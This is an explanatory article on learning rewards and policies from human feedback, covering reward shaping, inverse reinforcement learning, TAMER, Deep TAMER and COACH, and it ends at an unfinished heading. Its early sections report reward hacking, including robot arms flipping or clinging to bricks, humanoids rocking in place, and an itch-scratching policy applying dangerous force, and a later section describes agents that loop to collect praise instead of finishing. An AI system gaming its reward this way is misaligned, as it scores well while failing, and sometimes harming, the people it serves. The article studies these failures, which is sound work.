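# Learning reward functions and policies from human feedback on an agent's behaviour: scalar feedback, pairwise preferences and progress annotation

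## Why specify a task by feedback and not by demonstration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward, and there are three ways to do it. A designer can write a rule by hand, a person can demonstrate the task and let an algorithm infer the goal, or the agent can make its own attempts while a person judges them, an approach called learning from human feedback. Researchers have used learning from human feedback on robots, game-playing programs and chatbots, and the case for it rests largely on the problems with the other two methods.

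### The basic vocabulary

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasts 7.5 seconds and is divided into 150 steps. At each step the agent receives the *state*, which here is the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of both bricks. It then picks an *action*, which here is a speed for each of six arm joints and three fingers. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions in one attempt, and a *segment* is a short part of a trajectory.

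The *reward function* gives a number to each state or each pair of state and action. For stacking, the simplest one gives 1 when the first brick sits on the second and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a behaviour, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and three more quantities help with that. The *action-value* Q is the expected return after taking an action and following the current policy from then on. Suppose the arm's fingers have just closed on the brick, success earns a reward of 1 once, and there is no discounting. If the arm goes on to succeed in 80% of attempts after lifting and 30% after opening its fingers, the action-values are Q = 0.8 and Q = 0.3. The *value* of a state is the average of its action-values, weighted by how often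 the policy takes each action, and the *value function* V gives this number for every state. If the policy lifts 60% of the time and lets go 40% of the time, V = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The *advantage* of an action is Q − V, so it is +0.2 for lifting and −0.3 for letting go. Advantage depends on the policy, so once the arm always lifts, V rises to 0.8 and the advantage of lifting drops to zero, even though lifting still leads to success 80% of the time.

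### What goes wrong with hand-written rewards

Rewarding the arm only for a finished stack describes the task correctly but is nearly useless for training. An untrained arm almost never stacks a brick by chance, so almost every attempt returns zero, and Popov and colleagues found that the agent made no progress on the full task. They then added rewards for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping. The agent received 0.125 for getting its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the finished stack, with amounts in between that grew as the distances shrank. With all of these rewards, the arm learned the task.

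Under earlier versions of the reward, one agent held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it received the reward for stacking. Another flipped the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the other brick. It is easy to leave out one of these conditions. This behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*, where the agent scores highly on the reward without doing what the person wanted.

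Designers mostly find these holes when they cause problems. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight teams that had published driving agents all said they had written their reward as a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This tuning covers the situations the designer had in mind, but Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour in situations nobody thought of, such as on a new type of terrain.

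*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that language models can now write and tune reward functions, and that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. This does more to reduce the labour than to prevent flaws in the rewards. In some of the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, and its policies were scored with a reward supplied by the benchmark. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark reward and not in the training. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but few people would count rocking in place as walking.

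### Inferring the reward from a demonstration

With *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the designer doesn't have to write the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its classic form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to observe optimal behaviour and extract the reward function behind it. Imitation learning copies the person's actions instead, but a reward function transfers better to new situations. If somebody moves the second brick to a shelf, the copied arm movements no longer work, but a reward for placing one brick on the other still describes the task.

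Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a template that many of the methods fit. For the bricks it runs like this:

1. A person stacks the brick several times, and the system records the states and actions.
2. The designer chooses features φ of the situation, such as the distance from fingers to brick, the height of the brick and its alignment with the other one, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, with unknown weights.
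3. The algorithm starts from some set of weights and finds the best policy for them by reinforcement learning or planning.
4. It compares that policy's behaviour with the person's, for instance by the average total of each feature over an attempt, and shifts the weights to reduce the difference.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the behaviours are close enough.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) outputs a reward function, and ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward yields the final policy. In the best-known early success, IRL recovered weights on 24 features from an expert pilot's flights of a remote-controlled helicopter, and reinforcement learning on the resulting reward produced advanced manoeuvres. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every round involves solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

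It also has a more basic difficulty. Take a reward function that pays the same amount c in every state, whatever the arm does. Every policy then has the return

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

Under a constant reward, all policies tie, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one, and the constant reward explains the demonstration perfectly. (This requires attempts of equal or unlimited length. If an attempt can end early, a positive constant reward favours policies that prolong it.) More demonstrations do not resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so it has to be chosen on some basis other than the data.

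Ng and Russell chose by margin. Let R list the reward of every state, let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other one under the demonstrator's actions, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, so the condition requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. A constant reward passes with exactly zero to spare. Among the rewards that pass, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) recounts, Ng and Russell take the one that makes the gap between the best and the second-best action as large as possible, with a cap on the size of rewards and a penalty that keeps most of them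 at zero. The constant reward has no gap and loses. This works, but nothing in a demonstration shows that the person's real reward has a large gap, and Ng and Russell themselves offered the rule as a heuristic.

The other way is to assume that people make mistakes, and that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL gives an action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action-value under the best policy for the candidate reward. A small β means a nearly flawless demonstrator. Suppose a person in the state described above lifts the brick ten times out of ten. Under a constant reward, lifting and letting go are equally likely, so the chance of ten lifts is 1 in 1,024. Under a stacking reward that gives Q = 0.8 for lifting and Q = 0.3 for letting go, with β = 0.1, the chance is about 93.5%. The ten lifts are therefore strong evidence for the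 stacking reward over the constant one. The method returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Maximum-entropy IRL works with whole trajectories. Of all the distributions over trajectories that match the person's average features, it takes the most spread-out one. A variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular form of IRL when Gleave and Toyer (2022) surveyed the methods in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

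However, the inferred reward is only as good as the model of human error. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that likelihood methods tend to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, optimal or not. If a demonstrator always puts a brick down halfway to get a better grip, the robot will learn to assign reward to putting it down.

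### When a demonstration is hard to give

Feedback is most obviously useful when a person cannot do the task. Anyone can see whether a simulated figure is running properly, as The Gradient's article remarks, but hardly anyone could supply the control signals that make it run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that even when people can do the task, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) struggles to outperform their demonstrations.

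The robot's body also makes demonstration difficult. A person who stacks bricks by hand produces a record of a human arm, whose joints differ from the robot's. The alternative is to steer the robot by remote control, but Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, report that the interfaces are noisy and that many have fewer degrees of freedom than the robot, so one joystick has to control several joints in turn. Popov and colleagues add that if the policy sets motor torques directly, a human demonstration may not contain the necessary controls at all. The demonstrations that reach the algorithm are therefore often poor, with systematic errors that do not fit an assumption of random error.

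The last problem with demonstrations is that people do not always want a machine to do what they do. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people did not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they drove themselves. Even a perfect recording of their driving and a perfect IRL algorithm would have produced the wrong reward. These people could recognise the driving they wanted when they saw it, but they did not drive that way themselves.

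None of this makes demonstrations worthless. One good demonstration carries far more information than one verdict on an attempt, and some methods use both.

Recent work on IRL questions the assumption that the demonstrator is competent. Kim and colleagues take several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best, and keep every reward compatible with all the limits. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set, but the constant reward always stays in it unless they add a rule to exclude it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still learning the task. They prove that an observer who knows only that the person's average shortfall per step goes to zero can find out which actions are best, but has no guarantee of recovering the rewards. The term IRL has also widened.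 Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat fitting rewards to people's judgements of chatbot answers as a form of IRL, though their table of problem settings still lists learning from behaviour and learning from preferences separately.

### Letting the agent act and the person judge

With feedback, the agent attempts the task and the person judges how well it did, which takes less skill than demonstrating the task. Krakovna and colleagues write that it is often easier to tell whether an outcome has been reached than to specify it. For example, anyone who looks at a flipped brick can see that it has not been stacked. The person also sees the particular loophole the agent has found and can mark that behaviour down.

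People can easily judge an agent's behaviour when success and failure are visible, but for some tasks they need more information than a video shows. In a small sample, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that two raters agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their completion ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score on Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks (0.78), but only weakly on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks (0.36). One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, which is enough to cause severe pain but hard to see on a video.

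A system can use the judgements in two ways. One is to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts reward from observations, and run ordinary reinforcement learning on it. This mainly reduces the number of judgements people have to make. Popov and colleagues' arm needed up to 10 million steps to learn stacking, too many for people to judge, but a model fitted to a modest number of judgements can score the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues add that one can test a reward model before any policy depends on it. However, the model will have errors, and an agent that trains on it for millions of steps is likely to exploit them, much as the arm exploited the bottom face of the brick.

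The second way is to use the feedback to change the policy directly. If the person says "good" after the arm lifts the brick, the arm becomes more likely to lift in that state. The effect can be immediate, and the policy has no intermediate reward model to exploit. But this method produces no reward function that could train a different robot, and progress depends on the person continuing to respond. Kaufmann and colleagues note that direct methods have seen a revival in fine-tuning language models.

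The judgements come in three main kinds. *Scalar feedback* is a number, or a plus or minus sign, that the person gives to an action or a whole attempt. A *pairwise preference* is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better, for example after watching two clips of the arm. *Progress annotation* labels each moment of an attempt with how far the task has advanced, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The label might rise to 0.4 as the arm lifts the brick and fall to 0.1 when the arm drops it.

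## TAMER: a trainer's praise and criticism as labels on actions

The simplest way to use scalar feedback is to treat it as reward. A person presses a key for "good" or "bad", the program turns each key press into a number, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of those numbers. Two early systems worked roughly like this.

Cobot was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based chat world. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave users commands to reward or punish it, and counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. The algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and passed part of it back to earlier ones. Over five months in 2000, 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments. Most gave 20 or fewer, which was too few to reveal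 a preference. The most dedicated user gave feedback on 594 actions, and Cobot learned to choose that user's favourite word game with probability 0.99.

The average reward nevertheless fell during the experiment. Isbell and colleagues attributed this partly to boredom and partly to satisfied users, who stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. A lack of feedback can therefore mean that the user is satisfied, and an algorithm that treats it as a reward of zero loses that information.

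Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked people to train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot learned action-values from the sum of the person's reward and the task reward. People used the reward signal both to judge what the robot had just done and to encourage what it should do next. An algorithm that credits every signal to past actions will credit this encouragement to the wrong actions. After Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to accept guidance, it learned significantly better on several measures.

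### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

There is a deeper problem with adding up praise. Suppose a robot has to walk to a door, and the attempt ends when it gets there. A friendly trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door, nothing for a step away, and +10 for reaching it. The robot is one step from the door. If it takes that step, it earns 10 and the attempt is over. If it steps back and forward again for ever, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and its return is

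γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this comes to about 50, five times as much as finishing. With γ = 1, the sum grows without limit and exceeds any amount of praise at the door. With γ = 0.7, it is only 1.4, so the robot finishes.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone named this the *positive circuits problem*. A trainer could prevent it by giving −1 for every step back, since the loop's total reward would then be negative. But trainers tend to give more praise than criticism. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments. Forty-five had given more praise than criticism, and the other had given equal amounts. They also found that all the earlier systems had discounted future human reward unusually heavily, with γ = 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen robot. Nobody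 had pointed out this heavy discounting before, and it may have hidden the problem.

To test the idea, Knox and Stone took models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, and used each model as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with γ = 1, and all five went round in circuits.

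These trainers had originally taught an agent that maximised only immediate human reward, and they might have taught another kind of agent differently. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained a robot to cross a small grid, each with γ fixed from the start. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not (p = 0.44), with ten people or fewer in each group. There is therefore good evidence for discounting human reward heavily, but weaker evidence for ignoring future reward altogether.

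### Feedback as a label on an action

Knox and Stone (2008) had already proposed ignoring future feedback, for a different reason, in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They assumed that the trainer has already taken an action's long-term effects into account. For example, a trainer who criticises a badly placed Tetris piece does so because of the trouble it will cause later. An agent that also added up future feedback would count that trouble twice.

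On this view, feedback is a label on a recent action, much like the label "cat" on a photograph. The agent can learn to predict it by *supervised learning*, which means fitting a model to examples with known answers. The trainer's feedback is an unknown function H(s, a) of the state and the action, the agent fits an estimate Ĥ, and its policy is to take the action with the highest prediction:

π(s) = the action a that maximises Ĥ(s, a).

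TAMER does not sum rewards over the future, which amounts to setting γ = 0. The robot at the door predicts 10 for going forward and 0 for stepping back, so it goes forward.

The basic algorithm, in the version that Knox and Stone (2009) give in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, runs as follows:

1. Set the weights w of the model to zero. In the experiments the model was a weighted sum of features, so Ĥ = w · f, where f describes a state and an action.
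2. At each time step, read h, the total feedback since the last step.
3. If h is not zero, compute the error, h − w · f, using the features of the previous action.
4. Change the weights by α × error × f, where α is a small step size.
5. Observe the new state, predict the feedback for every available action, and choose the action with the highest prediction.
6. Store the features of that action, carry it out, wait for the next time step and return to line 2.

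In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a piece, and f lists how the placement changes the board, such as changes in column heights and in the number of holes (empty cells with a block above them). Suppose a piece creates two holes while the weights are zero, and the trainer presses the key for "bad" once, so that h = −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. With α = 0.01, the weight on holes becomes 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02. The prediction for a placement that would create three holes therefore falls by 0.06, and the agent becomes less likely to choose it, even though it has never tried it.

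The agent always takes the action it predicts the trainer will rate highest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, always taking the action that looks best would leave the agent stuck with its first habits. In TAMER, the trainer criticises a bad action until its predicted rating falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails if there is a better action that the trainer doesn't know about. The predictions need not be accurate, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

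Line 3 skips the update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped giving feedback because the agent already plays well. If silence counted as a label of zero, a well-trained agent would gradually unlearn its good predictions after the trainer left. However, the version of TAMER in Knox and Stone's grid experiment updated at every step, with or without feedback.

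### Which action the trainer meant

In the Tetris experiments, the agent acted less than once a second, so a trainer could judge each placement separately. In Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, it acted about every 0.15 seconds. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so the agent has already taken another action by the time they press a key.

Knox and Stone handle this by giving each recent action a *credit*, the probability that the trainer meant that action. They start from a distribution of human reaction times and measure how much of it falls within each action. For Mountain Car they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If every action lasts exactly 0.15 seconds and the key press comes just as one ends, the credits are:

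| When the action took place | Part of it within the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent averages the features of these actions, weighted by credit, and uses the average in place of f in lines 3 and 4. Some credit will go to actions the trainer did not mean to judge. These errors should mostly cancel out over many key presses, provided that trainers respond to what has happened and not to what they hope will happen next. Knox and Stone told the Mountain Car trainers not to give feedback on an action they merely expected, a habit Thomaz and Breazeal had observed in the kitchen task.

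### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in AI and four with no background in computer science. The AI researchers competed for a prize of Russian vodka or a dinner. Trainers pressed "p" for praise and "n" for criticism, several times if they felt strongly, and could give no feedback on a move. The instructions suggested criticising anything related to a bad pattern and heavily rewarding a wanted move when it appeared. Nobody told the trainers how the agent learned or which features it used.

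By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
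| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster at first but ended up performing far worse. The comparison with policy iteration is less straightforward than the table suggests, though. Knox and Stone write elsewhere in the 2009 paper that policy iteration started from hand-coded weights that already cleared about 30 lines, and that it reached several thousand lines after roughly 50 games. On those figures, TAMER's early lead was only about a factor of two and was short-lived.

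In principle, the trainer limits how well TAMER can perform. The agent tries to please the trainer and has no access to the score, so it cannot discover a strategy the trainer would not recognise as good. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. But the figure of 66 lines also reflects the learning algorithm. In the 2008 paper, Knox and Stone blamed the constant step size. They also suspected that a weighted sum of these features could express an excellent policy but could not model a person's feedback. Two years later, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, they reported that an improved algorithm did, anecdotally, five to ten times as well. That would be about 330 to 660 lines, still well short of policy iteration.

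In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people first drove the car themselves to find a good strategy, then trained three agents each, the first for practice. The experiment compared their agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well after three attempts and the other after twenty. The TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for about five attempts, after which they were level with it. Performance varied a good deal with the trainer. Agents trained by the best five people did better than both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for twenty attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

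Like an agent that copies a demonstration, a TAMER agent learns what to do but not what the task is for. To plan a detour when somebody blocks the usual path to the door, it would have to value the future, which brings back the loop. Knox and Stone (2014) partly solved this problem in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* by making the task continuing, so that the agent could still receive praise after reaching the goal. Agents could then look ahead successfully and learned more about the goal. However, when the agent updated its values mostly for nearby states, as it might have to in a large problem, the trainers' bias towards praise caused problems again.

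### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER needed a designer to pick useful features, such as the holes in Tetris. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that takes the game screen directly as input. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

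Two successive screens contain 51,200 pixel values, too many to learn from in a few minutes of feedback. Before collecting any feedback, Warnell and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress the screens into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from those numbers. They then needed the trainer's feedback only to train a small second network, which predicts h for each action from the 100 numbers. They also stored all the feedback and reused it. A trainer gave a signal about every 25 time steps, and the agent made an extra update from stored signals every 10 time steps.

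They dealt with delay slightly differently as well. Instead of averaging the features of recent actions, they treated each action as a separate example with the loss

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²,

where w is the probability that the trainer meant that action, with delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds equally likely.

Nine people trained an agent for 15 minutes each. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, and the other three played about as well. The original TAMER learned nothing useful when five people trained it on the same screens. Two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed with 15 minutes of training, and they did poorly at this game even after full training.

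So how well the agent can perform depends on how well the trainer can judge, and a trainer may judge better than they play. Bowling suits the method because each throw involves only a few decisions and the result is visible within seconds. The trainers' own scores were also easy to beat, since each had played only two games.

### Real-time feedback in 2025 and 2026

Later studies with more people confirmed that an agent's performance depends on who trains it. In *CREW* (2024), 50 people trained agents with a variant of Deep TAMER, and the 15 who did best on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. *GUIDE* (2024) replaced key presses with continuous ratings between −1 and 1. It added the feedback to the game's reward, as earlier work had, and fitted a model to the ratings so that training could continue after the person left.

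Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, went back to the ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants and found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times, perhaps because people expect more as the agent improves. They therefore turned the ratings into comparisons. Within each window of ten ratings, about five seconds, they recorded which behaviour in each of the 45 possible pairs the person had rated higher, counting differences below 5% of the scale as ties. A reward model fitted to these pairs beat GUIDE's in all three games when the ratings came from the 15 people with the best cognitive scores. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game. The best results came from letting the 50 people's models vote on each pair. In two of the games, agents trained on those votes beat agents trained on an expert-designed reward.

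Others have tried to replace the key press with brain signals. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a signal that the brain produces involuntarily when a person notices an error. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added this signal to the reward of a simulated robot arm. The success rate was 0.22 without the signal and between 0.14 and 0.37 with it, depending on its weight, but the standard deviations were between 0.32 and 0.45, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings of blood flow in the brains of 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made almost no difference, while adding it to the action-values helped. This fits the view that a person's reaction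 is a judgement of an action rather than a reward to sum. But the decoder learned from labels based on a near-optimal policy, so it may not have captured what the participants thought.

The closest recent relative of TAMER's labels is perhaps *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which a crowd marks single actions as right or wrong. It builds on a 2013 method called Advise, which assumes that each verdict is correct with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" than "wrong" verdicts, the probability that it is right is

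C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is about 0.94. The agent uses these probabilities to adjust its policy directly.

In robotics, people who watch a robot live now often do more than praise or criticise it. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), an operator sees the motion the robot is about to make and can take over before it goes wrong. The system pairs the robot's planned motion with the operator's and trains the policy to prefer the operator's. Taking over requires more skill than pressing a key, but it also shows the robot what it should have done. *FIERCE* (2026) replaces the live trainer with a learned evaluator that estimates the robot's progress and risk of failure as it works.

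## COACH: feedback that depends on how well the learner already does

TAMER fits a single function of the state and the action, so it works best if a trainer always responds to the same action in the same way. But when people teach other people, their feedback often depends on how skilled the learner already is. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for a slow, correct scale and criticise an advanced pupil for the same one. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people also train software agents this way, then built an algorithm for such feedback called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

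There were already hints that trainers' feedback depends on how well the learner is doing. Trainers in several studies, including Cobot's users, gave less feedback as training went on, perhaps because the agent had less left to improve, though they might also have been tired. A better test keeps the action fixed and changes only what the trainer has seen before.

### One step by a virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and saw examples of each. Bad dogs walked through the green squares, alright dogs took a roundabout route to avoid them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step,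 participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

Each person trained the dog for three episodes, but the dog followed a script regardless of their feedback. In the first two episodes, it behaved badly for one group, alright for another and well for a third. In the last episode, it took the alright route for everyone. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three groups' feedback on the first step of that episode, which was the same step from the same square for every group.

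| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The bad group differed significantly from both the alright and good groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise, so no fixed function of state and action can fit all three groups.

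This is good evidence that a learner's history can change the sign of the feedback, but it concerns one step on a small grid, and the participants had heard in advance how good their dog was. The dog also never learned, so people in the alright group had already watched it take the long way round twice, whatever they did with the slider, and some of their harshness may have been frustration. The drift that Ji and Chen found in real-time ratings also suggests that a learner's history affects feedback. They propose that in a search task, for instance, people may reward exploration early on and penalise it later, when they expect the agent to head for the target. However, it is hard to tell from their data whether people's standards rose or their ratings were just inconsistent.

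### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback measures the advantage of an action, Q − V. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with three actions, and it is easy to put numbers on them. Let the worst action have a value of 0, the middle one 1 and the best one 2, and suppose the agent already behaves optimally everywhere else, so that these values stay fixed. The advantages then depend only on what the agent tends to do in this state:

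| What the agent does | V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Worst or middle, half the time each | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Always the middle | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Middle or best, half the time each | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always the best | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action earns +1 while the agent habitually picks the worst one, and −1 once it habitually picks the best. Praise for an action also fades as the agent adopts it, because the action's advantage shrinks to zero. An agent with the best policy receives only zero or negative feedback.

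Animal trainers learn to give feedback similarly. They give bigger rewards for bigger improvements, reduce the treats once the animal has learned something, and at first reward a half-right action but later withdraw approval. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) count dependence on the policy as a strength of human feedback, because the trainer can respond to misbehaviour as it appears.

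The dog experiment only partly fits this theory. When the alright dog takes its usual step, the advantage is exactly zero, yet the mean feedback was −18.3, significantly below zero. The good group should have given the most negative feedback, since its dog had got worse, but its mean was closer to zero than the alright group's. People apparently judged the step partly against what the dog usually did and partly against what they wanted it to do.

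### The trainer in place of the critic

If feedback is advantage, an agent can learn from it without a model of the trainer. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy and π(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return ρ rises fastest:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a),

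where d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ.

The agent takes only one action at a time, so it cannot add up this sum directly. It can use each action it takes as a sample, but it takes some actions more often than others. Dividing by the action's probability corrects for that, and the update

Δθ = α × Q(s, a) × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

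points in the right direction on average. As before, α is a small step size.

One can also subtract from Q any number v(s) that is the same for every action in the state. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the changes in them add up to zero, and

Σₐ ∇π(s, a) v(s) = v(s) × ∇(1) = 0.

Choosing v(s) = V(s) turns Q into the advantage. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the "actor" and a second learned model, the "critic", estimates the advantage from rewards. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback f:

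Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Suppose the policy keeps a score for each of the three actions and chooses each with probability proportional to e raised to its score. It picks the worst action 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so V = 0.3. It tries the middle action, and the trainer gives the advantage, +0.7, as feedback. With α = 1, the middle action's score rises by 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, while the worst action's falls by 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the best action's by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The new probabilities are about 62% for the worst action, 25% for the middle and 13% for the best.

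If the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and nothing changes. A satisfied trainer can therefore stop, which was a problem for Cobot.

### Delay and eligibility traces

People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and they don't comment on every action. The version of COACH for robots, Real-time COACH, handles both problems with a fixed delay and an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less:

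1. Choose an action from the policy, carry it out and read the total feedback f since the last step.
2. Multiply the trace e by a number λ between 0 and 1.
3. Add ∇π/π for the action taken d steps ago, where d is the assumed delay.
4. Change θ by α × f × e.

TAMER spreads credit over a window of plausible reaction times. In COACH, the newest action to receive credit is always d steps old, and earlier actions are weighted by λ, λ² and so on. *GUIDE* also assumes a constant delay, but the assumption is easier to justify for *GUIDE* because its trainers rate the agent continuously by hovering a mouse.

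In the robot study, λ was 0.95 for ordinary feedback. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the weight on an action halved about every 0.45 seconds. A special button for strong praise used λ = 0.9999, which lengthened the halving time to nearly four minutes. One press could therefore reinforce almost everything the robot had done in a short training session.

### When COACH converges

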